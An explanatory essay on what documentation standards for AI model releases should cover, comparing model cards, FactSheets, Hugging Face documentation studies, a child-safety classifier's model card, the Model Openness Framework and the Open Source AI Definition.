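# What documentation standards for AI model releases should cover

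## What developers publish with an AI model, and for whom

An AI model is a computer program that gets most of its behaviour from numbers learned from data. Developers who release a model to other people usually publish documents with it, such as a licence, a technical report, a description of the training data, tables of test scores, and sometimes a long account of the dangers they looked for. Researchers, industry groups, standards bodies and legislatures have written templates, definitions, scoring schemes and laws on what such documents must or should contain. Some of these documentation standards cover only what the developer released, on what terms, and where it came from, while others also cover evidence about safety.

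### What a release consists of

A model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers it learns during training, and nobody can run the model without them. A release can also include code (inference code runs a finished model, training code produces one), training data, documents and a licence. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, groups these parts by what outsiders can do with them. People can query or adapt the model itself. Evaluation results, training data and notes on how the developer collected that data help people analyse risks. Training code and configuration settings help people rebuild the model. The groups overlap because rebuilding a model also requires its original training data.

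A developer can release any combination of these parts. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* sets out seven levels of access. At the most closed level, nobody outside the company can use the model. Hosted models, such as Midjourney's image generator and Anthropic's Claude 4, run on machines the developer controls, and people reach them through an app or an API, a connection for other software. Open-weight models, such as DeepSeek R1 and Meta's Llama 4, have weights that anyone can download. Fully open releases add the data and all the code, with no restrictions on use.

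Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that most open-weight releases leave out the training pipeline and the datasets. People often call these models "open source" anyway. Concordia AI, a social enterprise concerned with AI safety, wrote the framework with Z.AI, a Chinese developer that releases open-weight models.

A company that hosts its model can watch for abuse, block a user, fix a fault for everybody at once, or withdraw the model. Once people have downloaded the weights, the developer can do none of this. Platforms such as Hugging Face, the best-known site for sharing models, can take a file down, but copies remain elsewhere, and a user with some skill can train away the model's refusals in a few steps. The accompanying documents therefore matter more in an open release. Tse and colleagues name documentation and the choice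 of release channel as the two decisions that matter most at deployment. However, the documents are not always passed on with the files, and restrictions on use are often lost when somebody modifies a model and uploads the new version.

Some developers expand access to a model in stages. Z.AI first let vetted security partners evaluate its GLM-5.3 model in controlled settings, then widened access and opened an API, and finally published the full weights. A hosted product may also include filters that screen requests and answers, and these may not come with the weights. A safety score measured with the filters on may not hold for the model without them, so readers need to know which version the developer tested.

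A model can be available without being usable. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Beyond Release* that the chips needed to run Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta, cost at least $200,000. They also treat documentation as a condition of access, because sparse documentation limits what researchers can do with a model they already have.

*AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) describes model documentation as scattered across white papers, code repositories, blog posts, model cards (short documents on a model's uses, test results and limits) and system cards (longer reports on a model as deployed, mostly covering safety tests and safeguards). Some model cards give the architecture, training data and evaluation settings, while others are only a few short paragraphs. Many developers also don't revise the documentation when they update the model.

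### Openness, provenance and evidence about behaviour

Heron is an imaginary language model whose developer publishes a document with it. Nearly everything that could go into that document falls under one of three headings.

Openness is about what a reader may use and on what terms. The Heron document might contain the sentence: "You may use, change and redistribute the weights for any purpose, including commercial ones; we have not released the training data."

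Provenance is the record of where a model and its data came from and how they have changed, including sources, base models and versions. For example, a developer might write, "We made Heron 2.1 by training Heron 2.0 further on 60,000 court judgments published between 2010 and 2024."

Evidence about behaviour and risk comes from tests. The document might report, "Outside testers tried 400 times to make Heron write working malware and succeeded 11 times." This is an example of red-teaming, in which people or programs try to make a model misbehave. More generally, a safety evaluation measures whether a model can cause or help cause harm and how well its safeguards work. A bias evaluation measures whether the model performs worse for some groups of people or treats them differently. Security also partly belongs in this category, though with complications.

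The developer already knows the facts about openness and should know most of the facts about provenance. Developers have to run experiments to produce evidence about behaviour, and the meaning of that evidence depends on how they ran them. Eleven successes in 400 attempts is much more reassuring if the testers were experts who had a month than if they were amateurs who had an afternoon.

The headings overlap in places, most of all on training data. Openness covers whether outsiders can download the data, and provenance covers where the developer got it. An imbalance in the data may also point to a bias in the model.

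A documentation template can cover many topics and still require very little. *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026) is a draft voluntary standard from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Its basic model template has fields for usage rights, training, evaluation and more, but requires only the one that identifies the model. A more detailed default version makes the licence mandatory if outsiders can get access under specific terms, leaves lineage (which earlier models this one derives from) optional, and recommends an analysis of risks and impacts if somebody has already publicly documented harm from this model or a similar one. Comparing how two standards cover safety therefore involves checking whether either requires developers to report on it.

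### What "security" refers to

The word "security" causes more confusion than any other in this field, because it covers three separate problems.

One risk is that a model file has been tampered with. Some file formats can carry executable code, so loading a downloaded model can run a program that an attacker has hidden in it. Underhill (2026), in *Malicious Hugging Face Models Could Trigger Remote Code Execution*, reported a flaw in a widely used software library that let a malicious model do this even with the library's protective setting switched on. The attack could expose the victim's cloud credentials. Attackers do use this method. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution* (2026) cites a scan by Zhao and colleagues that found 91 malicious models and 9 malicious dataset scripts. *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (2026) describes four more real samples, which its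 authors reported to Hugging Face; the platform removed one of the models within two days. The safetensors file format, which Hugging Face introduced in 2022, solves part of the problem because it cannot run code on loading. Readers also need a way to confirm that the file is the one the developer made.

Another risk is that someone steals the weights. This mainly concerns companies that keep their weights private, since anyone can download open weights. A thief could remove the model's safeguards and use it without the developer watching. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of weights as of December 2025, though it judged that current protection may be insufficient against sophisticated attackers. Solaiman recounts that the weights of the image generator Stable Diffusion leaked in 2022, 12 days after its developer opened a hosted version.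 Documentation on this point describes the company's defences rather than the model, and too much detail would help attackers.

The last is misuse of the model to attack other people's systems. This depends on whether the model can find and exploit weaknesses in software, which only a test of its behaviour can show. It can happen with a genuine model file, whether the weights are well guarded or deliberately public.

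NIST, the same US institute, draws a similar line in its draft Cyber AI Profile, which separates securing the components of AI systems, using AI for defence, and thwarting attacks that use AI. Tampered files and stolen weights fall under the first category, and misuse falls under the third. A standard that requires signed files and one that requires tests of hacking ability can both be described as covering security, but a developer could meet either one without learning anything relevant to the other.

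### Who reads the documents, and to decide what

Allison-Hope and Wallace (2026) argue in the Tech Policy Press article *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience* that a company should identify its readers and the decisions they face before choosing what to disclose. They borrow a test from financial and sustainability reporting, where both have worked for decades, that treats information as material if leaving it out could reasonably be expected to change a reader's decision. Investors allocating capital, governments making and enforcing policy, civil society groups defending people's rights and researchers working on safety need different information, so no single report will serve them all. Some of these readers care about the model, some about the whole system built around it, and some about the company. Both authors have a stake in the matter, as Wallace works for Partnership on AI,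 a non-profit that has drafted disclosure recommendations for companies, and Allison-Hope is a consultant to it. The test is still useful, and it applies well to the readers of documents about a particular model.

Developers who build on a model need its licence, version history and known limits to decide whether they may use it and whether it suits their product, but they often can't find this information. *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse* (2026) gathers earlier audits of Hugging Face that found incomplete documentation, poor version control and licences that change as a model moves from one site to another.

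Researchers decide what to study and whose claims to check. Open weights help them greatly because they can inspect the model directly and rerun safety tests without asking permission. Tse and colleagues count this among the main benefits of openness, but they also want model and system cards to disclose how a developer monitors a model's internal reasoning for safety and what risk remains despite the monitoring. Researchers can't learn this from the weights because it concerns the developer's practice.

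Buyers, such as a hospital or a city administration, decide whether to adopt a model for a given job, but few have the staff to run their own tests. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark of language models for the German public sector, argues that poor documentation shifts the burden of assessing risk from the provider to the institution that adopts the model.

Regulators decide whether a developer has met its legal duties and whether to step in. They need records they can compare across companies. Unlike most readers, they may be able to demand material the public never sees.

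Members of the public decide whether to believe a model's answer and whether to type in something private. Existing documents probably do not help them much. In *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?*, Smith, Chopra and colleagues (2026) surveyed 250 users of generative AI, 94 people who build with it and 56 policymakers. Only 29% of the users knew of system cards or had used one, compared with 73% of the builders and 68% of the policymakers. The figures for model cards were similar. Users who knew of system cards found them less useful than builders did. Among users, 28% said that current transparency practices reflect their needs "very well", compared with 53% among builders.

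The survey recruited largely through a paid online panel and personal contacts, so its percentages are a rough guide to the wider population. The pattern is still plausible, given what each group wanted. Across the survey's scenarios, users valued sources, plain explanations and some indication of how confident the system was, all of which belong in the product itself. When the scenario changed from a low-stakes question to one about health, the share of users who wanted to know the system's limits rose from 12% to 44%. When builders had to choose between models, they became more interested in details such as training data, audits and benchmarks. The documents that accompany a release are far better suited to choosing between models than to meeting users' needs, and most of the public will benefit from them only indirectly, through specialists who read them.

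### Testing, recording and publishing

People who argue about documentation often don't separate whether a developer should test for something, whether it should record the result, and whether it should publish the result. Suppose Heron's developer wonders if the model could help someone break into a company network. The developer can choose whether to test for this. If it does, it can keep a full record, with every prompt, transcript and failed attempt, or only a final score. If it keeps the full record, it could give that to a regulator, give business customers a summary, and publish a paragraph.

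The reasons for testing a model differ from the reasons for publishing the results. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* holds that developers should evaluate the risks of open-weight models before releasing them, including risks that appear after someone retrains the model and removes its protections, because nobody can recall the weights after release. This reason for testing applies even if no outsider reads the results.

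Amironesei and Dunietz note that documenting a model brings together information that would otherwise stay scattered among teams, and that this would help a company even if it threw the document away before release. Documentation takes staff time and sometimes slows the release.

Publication lets outsiders examine the developer's decisions, and Amironesei and Dunietz observe that staff often behave differently when they expect others to see their choices. It also has drawbacks that a private record largely avoids. Evaluation results that help a buyer judge a model can also help an attacker, and details of the training data can expose trade secrets or personal information. Long documents can overwhelm their intended readers. Amironesei and Dunietz therefore expect internal records to be fuller than public ones, with separate versions for partners and regulators where needed.

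Readers who confuse these decisions can misinterpret what a document leaves out. If a public document has no bias results, the developer may have run no bias test, or may have run one and kept the results private. Similarly, a standard may have no section on red-teaming because its writers think red-teaming is unnecessary, or because they want the results to appear somewhere else.

The dispute over scope is mostly about what developers should record and publish. Supporters of a narrow scope want a standard for model releases to cover openness and provenance and leave safety evidence to other documents. Supporters of a broad scope want the same standard to also cover safety evaluation, red-teaming, bias and security, because they think nobody can responsibly choose or use a model without knowing how it behaves. Some lawmakers have chosen a tiered scope, which gives every developer a short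 list of duties and adds more for the riskiest models or the largest companies.

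## Model cards: one template for performance, bias and risks

The idea of a broad scope goes back to *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018), which recommended that anyone who releases a trained model publish a "model card" of one or two pages with it. The group, most of whom worked at Google, presented the proposal at a conference in January 2019, so later writers usually date it to that year.

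Mitchell and colleagues were responding to faults that emerged only after companies had put models into use. Joy Buolamwini, then a graduate student at MIT, found that commercial face recognition systems failed to detect her face, and her later research with others showed that such systems had disproportionately high error rates for darker-skinned women. Buyers could not have learned this from the documents supplied with the models. Mitchell and colleagues compare this to car safety, where engineers introduced crash-test dummies with female proportions only after researchers found that women were more likely than men to suffer serious head injuries in side impacts.

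The proposed card has nine sections:

| Section | What the developer reports |
|---|---|
| Model details | Developer, date, version, type of model, licence, contact address |
| Intended use | The uses and users the developer had in mind, and uses to avoid |
| Factors | Groups of people, equipment and surroundings that may affect performance |
| Metrics | The measures of performance and the reasons for choosing them |
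| Evaluation data | The test datasets, why the developer chose them and how it prepared them |
| Training data | The same details if possible, otherwise at least the mix of groups in the data |
| Quantitative analyses | Results for each factor and for combinations of factors |
| Ethical considerations | Sensitive data, possible harms and steps taken to reduce them |
| Caveats and recommendations | Gaps in the testing and advice to users |

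The model card template has one line for the licence, and developers may keep most details of their training data confidential. Nearly everything else in it covers how the model behaves, for whom it works and what harm it could do. The template omits security. The proposal mentions adversarial testing, which overlaps heavily with what is now called red-teaming, only as a separate tool that could complement the card, alongside third-party audits.

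### Results for each group of people

The central demand is that developers report results separately for each relevant group. Suppose that Heron, the imaginary language model, sorts patients' messages to a clinic into urgent and non-urgent. Native speakers wrote 80% of the test messages, and Heron sorts 95% of these correctly. People writing in a second language wrote the other 20%, and Heron sorts 70% of those correctly. Its overall accuracy is:

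0.80 × 95% + 0.20 × 70% = 76% + 14% = 90%

If a card gives only the 90% average, readers can't see that Heron makes mistakes six times as often on the second-language messages (30% against 5%). The average also misleads any clinic whose patients differ from the people in the test. If half of a clinic's messages come from second-language speakers, Heron's accuracy there will be about 82.5%. A rival model that scores 88% for both groups would serve this clinic better, despite its lower average. If the card reports results for each group, the clinic can do this calculation itself.

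Mitchell and colleagues also want results for combined groups, because accuracy can look fine by sex and by age but be poor for a combination of the two. If four groups are the same size, and accuracy is 98% for younger women and older men but 82% for older women and younger men, then accuracy is exactly 90% for women, for men, for younger people and for older people. Mitchell and colleagues illustrate the problem with a 1976 lawsuit against General Motors. The women the company hired were White secretaries and the Black people it hired were men in factory jobs, but the judges reasoned that a company employing many women and many Black people could not be discriminating against Black women.

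The type of error also matters. People who run a surveillance system may care most about false negatives (cases the model misses), while the people under surveillance have more to fear from false positives (false alarms). The proposal therefore recommends publishing several error rates, with margins of uncertainty, and explaining which ones the developer tried hardest to reduce.

One sample card covers a model that detects smiles in photographs of celebrities. Its "smiling" labels were wrong much more often for older men than for other groups, and it missed more real smiles among men as a whole. Mitchell and colleagues concluded that the model might suit an app that picks out cheerful photos, but perhaps not a diverse public. A second card covers two versions of a tool that estimates how likely readers are to find a comment toxic. The first version performed badly on sentences containing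 words such as "gay" and "lesbian", while the fifth performed far more evenly, so a card written for one version could be seriously inaccurate for another.

Reporting by group requires test data with group labels, which developers often lack. According to its card, the smile detector could not be tested by race or skin type, although both were known from earlier research to be sources of error. Collecting such labels is also difficult, because race and gender are sensitive and an annotator may guess wrongly from a photograph. Mitchell and colleagues prefer labels that people have chosen for themselves, or else labels clearly marked as someone else's perception. They also concede that a card's reliability depends on the person who writes it, and that standardisation was unlikely to prevent misleading cards soon.

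### FactSheets and the work of filling them in

IBM researchers proposed a similar document, the FactSheet, at about the same time. They modelled it on the supplier's declaration of conformity, in which a manufacturer states that its product meets specified requirements. For *Experiences with Improving the Transparency of AI Models and Services* (2019), Hind, Houde and colleagues then asked developers to fill in some FactSheets.

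Their sample FactSheet had 39 questions. Many resembled the sections of a model card, but others covered security in more depth, including how somebody could attack or abuse the service, whether the developer had checked it against inputs designed to fool it, and the plan for a security breach. Nine developers in the company each wrote a FactSheet for one of their own models. The researchers later gave six of them a version with only ten questions, along with an hour-long session with a researcher. The developers liked the shorter form but still found the task "difficult and time-consuming".

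Documentation was difficult partly because people forgot what they had done. In one case, reconstructing how a data scientist had transformed the training data took several hours over two days, even though the dataset had only 1,000 rows and the data scientist was still available. Developers also struggled to guess what readers would need and worried about revealing proprietary details.

The answers about bias were the most worrying. Most developers assumed that bias would not be an issue, and some declared the question not applicable even when the researchers' follow-up questions showed that it might be. A reader of the finished FactSheet would probably take "not applicable" to mean that somebody had checked. Hind and colleagues suggest replacing the blank field with a guided series of questions. This might help, but a developer who doesn't know how bias arises also needs training or a colleague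 who does.

The study was small and took place inside one company, but it found two settings in which writers knew their readers. In human resources, a known group of managers reviewed models that recommend salaries. In financial services, teams separate from the original developers wrote about 100 pages per model for regulators whose criteria they knew.

### What developers write on Hugging Face

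Model cards have been widely adopted, at least as a format. In *What's documented in AI?*, Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024) examined every model on Hugging Face as of 1 October 2022. Of 74,970 models, 32,111 (about 43%) had a card, and those models accounted for 90.5% of downloads. A program searched each card's headings and text for keywords to determine which sections its writer had filled in.

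| Section | All 32,111 cards | 100 most downloaded |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

Most results in the evaluation sections that did exist were averages over a whole test set. Even developers who reported tests therefore rarely gave separate results for different groups, which Mitchell and colleagues had wanted most. The shares of cards with evaluation sections and with limitations sections were also falling.

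These figures are dated, since the cards predate ChatGPT, and the method has weaknesses. Keyword searches can miss a section with an unusual title. The researchers also removed tables before the analysis, and developers often put test scores in tables, so the 15.4% for evaluation may be too low. The figure for limitations may be too high, because a card could count as having that section with only a sentence or two. The sample included every hobby project on the site, but this explains only part of the gaps, since the 100 most popular cards had them too.

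*AI Transparency Atlas*, published in December 2025, examines a newer and much smaller sample of 100 Hugging Face model cards. It sorts their contents into 11 categories and grades each category as detailed, merely mentioned or absent. Over 90% of the cards covered the model's architecture, its evaluation metrics and the computing power it needs. About 65% covered safety evaluation, about 60% covered bias, and about 60% covered uses to avoid. About 20% covered interpretability, meaning how far people can explain the model's workings. Interpretability is the only safety-critical category below 50% in the paper's text, although a caption describes such categories as "often" below that level. The stronger finding is that many cards that mentioned safety or bias did so superficially.

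The paper doesn't explain how the 100 cards were chosen or who graded them, so the percentages may not hold for the site as a whole. They also can't show whether documentation has improved since 2022, because a jump in evaluation from 15% to over 90% could easily come from a different choice of models and a looser definition. The cards used 947 different section names, including 97 for usage information alone. This makes any automated comparison error-prone, which matters for both studies.

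*AI Transparency Atlas* also describes a separate test of 50 models, including some from leading laboratories, which publish much longer system cards. A program searched the web for documentation, and three language models graded what it found by majority vote. The scoring scheme gives 45% of the marks to safety evaluation and critical risks. The models lost the most points on deceptive behaviour (148), hallucinations (124) and child safety (116), out of a possible 200 each. A low score may mean that the developer published nothing or that the search missed what it published. The paper's text describes 23 subsections in the scheme, but its table lists 36.

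### Too much to ask, or nobody to enforce it

Despite their flaws, both studies suggest that developers document how they built a model more readily than where it fails. One explanation is that a broad template is too demanding for most people who release models.

The pattern of gaps partly supports this. A developer can copy training settings from a configuration file, but a bias result requires suitable test data, a choice of groups and some expertise. Liang and colleagues had a Hugging Face employee write detailed cards for 42 popular models, which took an average of 40 minutes each. That is enough time to collect existing facts, but not to design and run a new bias test. Environmental impact was the least common section, and software had written about 85% of the sections that did exist as a by-product of building the model, with no effort from the developer.

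The other explanation is that developers face no consequences for leaving sections blank. *AI Transparency Atlas* favours this view, noting that documentation is mostly voluntary, competes with product work for staff time, and gets little outside checking. The hundred-page documents in banking suggest that firms can do far more when a regulator expects it. Commercial rewards seem too weak to have the same effect. When Liang and colleagues compared downloads before and after adding their cards, downloads rose 29% for one batch of models, while the other batch showed no benefit over models without new cards.

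Lack of enforcement better explains the blanks left by large companies, which have the money and staff to run the tests. For a student who uploads a modified model, the template's demands are the more plausible obstacle. Making every section compulsory for everybody would fill the blanks, but the text might have little value. Among the 100 most downloaded cards, 89% of the completed limitations sections already contained disclaimers, such as a warning that a model is not a clinical diagnostic tool. IBM's developers answered the bias question too. A rule would need somebody to check the quality of the answers, which takes much more work than checking that a heading exists.

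### A card for a child-safety classifier

A recent model card shows how readers can use the sections that developers often neglect. Online platforms can find known images of child sexual abuse material (CSAM) by comparing digital fingerprints. Images that nobody has identified before have no fingerprint on file, so platforms look for them with classifiers, which are models that sort items into categories.

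Until late 2026, buyers had almost no evidence about how well these classifiers worked. François, Mitchell and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI 'Model Cards' Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety*, wrote that organisations routinely gave up on such tools because they couldn't evaluate them. Possessing the images is illegal in most countries, so a buyer can't assemble a test set. There were fewer than five commercial classifiers for new material, so vendors faced little competitive pressure to publish results. No vendor wanted to be the first to publish imperfect figures that nobody could compare with a rival's.

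On 16 November 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a model card for a new image classifier, with sections on intended uses, demographic performance and known limitations. According to ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026), this was the first model card for a classifier of this kind. ROOST makes free safety software and was a launch partner for the classifier, so it has an interest in the classifier's success.

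*OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* (Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in the card's results by group, the main detection signal caught about 61.3% of the abuse images tagged as showing Black children, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups. ROOST adds that performance was also weaker on images of the youngest children and that OpenAI had not yet tested the classifier on video. A platform that knows this can keep other safeguards in place for video and send more borderline images to human reviewers. It can also lower the threshold score for flagging an image, which reduces misses but increases false alarms.

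The card also explains why precision, the share of flagged images that really show abuse, can differ greatly between testing and a live platform. One reason is that abuse images are much rarer among ordinary uploads than in test sets. For example, a hypothetical classifier catches 90% of abuse images and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. In a test set with 1,000 images of each kind, it flags 900 abuse images and 10 harmless ones, for a precision of about 99%. Among a million uploads that include 100 abuse images, it flags 90 abuse images and about 10,000 harmless ones, so precision falls below 1%. A platform that used the test figure to decide how many reviewers it needed would have far too few.

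Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) reports OpenAI's estimate that the real classifier would flag 48% fewer user uploads than the company's existing tool while finding roughly the same number of abusive images, so reviewers would see about half as many images. Early partners measured different things. At one company, reviewers confirmed 72% of the high-confidence flags as new abuse material, a measure of precision. Another found that the classifier detected 90% of cases involving drawings or animations, a measure of recall.

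Publishing a classifier's weaknesses could help offenders evade detection. François and colleagues answer that offenders find weaknesses anyway, and that platforms should layer their defences so that no single failure is decisive. This argument is persuasive for error rates, since a detection rate for a whole group gives an offender little help in getting a particular image past the system, but less so for detailed accounts of which images the classifier misses and why.

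OpenAI produced the demographic figures itself, using estimated age, race and sex. Other vendors publish no model cards, so buyers can't tell whether a rival's classifier has a smaller gap. François and colleagues had proposed a remedy in April, in which a trusted body such as the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children would hold a secure test set, run each developer's model on it, and return results by group in a standard format that could go into a model card.

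## The Model Openness Framework and the Open Source AI Definition: safety left out on purpose

A model card reports how a model behaves and for whom it fails. Two standards from 2024 instead cover which parts of a model the developer has released and whether the licences let anyone use, study, change and share them. The Model Openness Framework sorts releases into three classes, and the Open Source AI Definition sets conditions for calling an AI system open source. Both standards deliberately and explicitly exclude safety.

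Both groups wanted to stop openwashing, the practice of calling a model open when its licence restricts users or the developer has withheld most of its parts. White, Osborne and colleagues (2024), in *The Model Openness Framework*, describe licences that forbid training other models on the outputs, and others that require users to negotiate new terms once some condition is met. Some people fine-tune a restricted model (train it further) and release the result under a permissive licence they had no right to grant, which can cause legal trouble for later users. White and colleagues also cite a count in which 64.67% of models on Hugging Face had no licence.

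### Seventeen components and three classes

White works at the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts Linux and many other open-source projects. The framework distinguishes openness, which is whether the released parts have permissive licences, from completeness, which is how many of the parts the developer has released. People usually mix the two up when they call a model "open". If a developer publishes every file but forbids commercial use, the release is complete but not open. Publishing only the weights under a permissive licence makes a release open, though far from complete.

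The framework lists 17 components, and each class includes everything in the class below it.

| Class | Components it adds | What outsiders can then do |
|---|---|---|
| III. Open Model | Architecture, final weights, technical report, evaluation results, model card, data card, sample outputs (optional) | Use, adapt and redistribute the model, including in products |
| II. Open Tooling | Code for training, inference and evaluation, evaluation data, supporting libraries and tools | Study the training process and check the benchmark claims |
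| I. Open Science | Research paper, datasets, data preprocessing code, weights from intermediate stages of training, metadata (optional) | Audit the whole process and build a similar model |

Each component needs an open licence suited to its type. Code needs a licence approved by the Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that maintains the definition of open-source software. Documents should have a text licence such as Creative Commons Attribution. White and colleagues prefer an open-data licence for weights, which they treat as data because a weights file contains numbers and no instructions. They also accept software licences such as Apache 2.0, which many developers already use, but warn that most permissive licences do not address the right to modify and redistribute weights.

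Training data is the exception. Class I requires the developer to provide the datasets, but under any licence or none. (The paper contradicts itself here, since its list of limitations states that data must have an open licence.)

A restrictive licence on one component can lower the class of the whole release. Suppose the developer of Heron, the imaginary language model, publishes everything needed for Class II but allows only non-commercial use of the inference code. That code no longer counts towards the class, so Heron drops to Class III. If the developer put the same restriction on the weights, Heron would get no class, regardless of what else was released.

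### Self-declared badges

Developers classify their own models. They list every file they made, match the files to the 17 components, check each licence against the accepted ones, and find the highest class whose requirements the model fully meets. They then write a configuration file, a short machine-readable list of the components and their licences, and claim the class. The Model Openness Tool, a website, can classify a model from a form and supply a badge for the project's page.

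No central authority checks the claim. Anyone who thinks a developer has misrepresented a model can file a dispute or complain to the organisation that hosts the project. White and colleagues set out no procedure for deciding a dispute, and the only penalty they mention is damage to the developer's reputation. The European Open Source AI Index, which grew out of a July 2023 ranking of chat models, has outside researchers rate the models instead. Self-declaration takes much less work and can cover small projects that no researcher would rate, but it relies on users who have the time and knowledge to complain.

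### What the framework leaves to others

Section 9.2 of the paper, "Out of Scope", excludes "AI safety (including bias, fairness, and trustworthiness), performance testing, red-teaming, security and privacy", as well as "model provenance" and the components used to serve a model to customers. White and colleagues write that all of these are "best addressed through alternative methods and means", but they don't name any.

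The exclusion of provenance applies to the model's own ancestry, and the paper still lists data provenance as a benefit. If a developer releases the training data, outsiders can work out where it came from, trace a bias to its source or find out how personal information got in. This benefit mostly comes with Class I, the only class that requires the datasets. At Class III, readers get a data card, which should describe how the developer collected the data, but the developer need not let anyone inspect the data itself.

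The framework also records a little about a model's ancestry, despite the exclusion. The configuration file has an "origin" field for the name and version of the base model, though formats designed for provenance record far more. LF AI & Data, the branch of the Linux Foundation responsible for the framework, weakened this provision in the formal version of the rules, *The Model Openness Framework (MOF) Specification* (2024). The specification's appendix says the configuration file is now recommended rather than compulsory, but another passage still makes it mandatory.

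Safety is also optional within the required documents. The specification uses "MUST" for requirements and "SHOULD" for recommendations. A developer MUST publish a model card, which SHOULD cover risks and how the developer has reduced them. A developer MUST also publish evaluation results, including benchmark scores, but the tests "can evaluate any factor". The specification lists bias and toxicity as examples but does not require a test for either. Heron could therefore qualify as an Open Model even if its only published result were a school mathematics score.

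The rules on evaluation would cause problems if they extended to red-teaming. A developer who builds a custom benchmark MUST publish it in full, and the raw outputs of an evaluation need an open licence. These rules are sensible for mathematics questions, but applied to the red-teaming of Heron, they would mean publishing all 400 attempts to get malware out of the model, along with the 11 pieces of working malware. A framework designed to make everything public is poorly suited to evidence that is partly dangerous to publish, and this is a better reason for the exclusion than any that White and colleagues give.

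### GPT-J and BLOOM

White and colleagues illustrate their idea of openness with two language models from research collaborations, EleutherAI's GPT-J and BigScience's BLOOM. GPT-J has an Apache 2.0 licence, which lets people use it for any purpose. BLOOM has a Responsible AI Licence, or OpenRAIL, which lets people use, change and share the model but bars certain harmful uses. Both models are open on Solaiman's gradient of release. Under the Model Openness Framework, GPT-J is open but BLOOM is only "source-available", meaning that people can get the files but not on open terms.

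The comparison is based only on the licences. The Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions*, which accompanies the Open Source AI Definition, also lists BLOOM among the models that would probably meet the definition if their developers changed the licence terms. BLOOM therefore fell short because of a clause its developers had added to prevent harm.

This makes the framework less neutral on safety than its scope statement suggests. The amount of safety testing has no effect on a model's class, but a model whose developer forbids dangerous uses gets no class at all. Meta's Llama models have this problem, among others. Gizmodo's *What Does Open Source AI Actually Mean* reports that their licences limit some commercial uses and prohibit uses that might break the law or cause harm, and that the training data is not fully disclosed.

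The rule has a long history in software. Open-source licences allow any use because their authors didn't want each developer deciding who may run a program and why, and because users can't easily combine code from dozens of projects if each forbids different uses. Use restrictions also protect less than they seem to. Someone with a copy of BLOOM can ignore the licence in private, and restrictions often get lost when people upload modified versions. Richard Fontana, a lawyer at the software company Red Hat, argues in TechTarget's *A legal minefield* that use restrictions may be well meant but are difficult to interpret. A restrictive licence can still bind a company that cares about its legal position, and it gives the developer grounds to act against a known abuser, so excluding such licences does lose some protection, though probably not much.

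### How the Definition's drafts dealt with safety

The Open Source Initiative began work on a definition of open-source AI in 2022 and released version 1.0 on 28 October 2024 (Open Source Initiative, 2024). The definition requires developers to grant the freedoms to use, study, modify and share the system. It also requires them to release the weights, the code that prepared the data and trained the model, and all the training data they can legally share, so that people can modify the system. For data that nobody can share, such as medical records, a detailed description is enough, but it should let a hospital build a dataset with the same structure from its own patients' records.

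The Definition and the framework can give different results for the same model. A Class III release needs no training code, so it can earn an "Open Model" badge and still fail the Definition. A medical model trained on private records can satisfy the Definition but can't reach Class I.

Some participants wanted the Definition to include safety. On a panel described in the Open Source Initiative's *Deep Dive* (2024), Kirstie Whitaker proposed that the Definition include reflections on the SAFE-D principles, five ethical goals developed at the Alan Turing Institute. The first of these goals covers safety.

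The preamble to version 0.0.2 of the Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source AI Definition*, the earliest public draft, says people need the freedoms of open source to build systems that are "fair, reliable, transparent, trustworthy, secure and safe". But a paragraph headed "Out of scope issues" says the Definition doesn't cover how to make a system ethical, trustworthy or responsible, "although it doesn't prevent it". Another line warns that an open-source system won't necessarily be safe or secure. The Open Source Initiative therefore never promised a safety standard, and it removed the preamble's hope for safe systems before it removed the disclaimer.

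That happened in version 0.0.3, in late 2023. Open Source Initiative's *Closing the 2023 rounds of Deep Dive AI* describes the change as cleaning up a "word soup" by confining loaded words such as "trustworthy", "reliable" and "fair" to the out-of-scope section. However, the new preamble still mentioned systems that are "reliable and transparent". Version 0.0.2 had also listed a fifth freedom, to verify that a system gives the results it is supposed to, but by version 0.0.5 the list had only four. In that draft the Open Source Initiative added that it supported efforts to discuss responsible AI, including through government regulation, but "as a separate conversation".

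Finally, in April 2024, the Open Source Initiative moved the out-of-scope section, with its disclaimer, from the Definition to a separate list of frequently asked questions, according to its forum post on version 0.0.8. The answer there states that the Definition does not "guide or enforce" ethical or responsible development, but does not prevent developers from following such principles. It refers readers to the principles for responsible AI published by the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries.

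The claim about barriers is too strong. As BLOOM shows, a developer who thinks responsibility includes forbidding harmful uses does face a barrier. Moving the disclaimer also created a problem, because someone who reads only the Definition no longer learns that safety is outside its scope. Meanwhile, the Open Source Initiative's main page for *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0* lists "Transparency & Safety" first among the benefits of open-source AI. The text under that heading is more careful, and mentions information for audits and faster safety research.

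### Facts that anyone can check

White and colleagues call their approach "more objective" than frameworks that tell developers how to build or release a model. Anyone can look up whether the Open Source Initiative has approved a licence, and a program can compare a list of files with the 17 components. A safety assessment, by contrast, depends on judgments about which harms to test for, how to test for them and how much failure to tolerate. Two competent reviewers should agree on whether Heron's licence allows commercial use, but they may disagree on whether 11 successful attacks in 400 make the model too dangerous to release.

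A yes-or-no answer is useful to people who adopt software. Pamela Chestek, a lawyer in the field quoted by the open-source news site LWN, says companies can adopt open-source software without friction because they know immediately that they have all the freedoms they need. A custom licence forces them to start an evaluation from scratch. A definition that mixed licence terms with safety judgements would have the same effect, because companies could no longer rely on the label alone.

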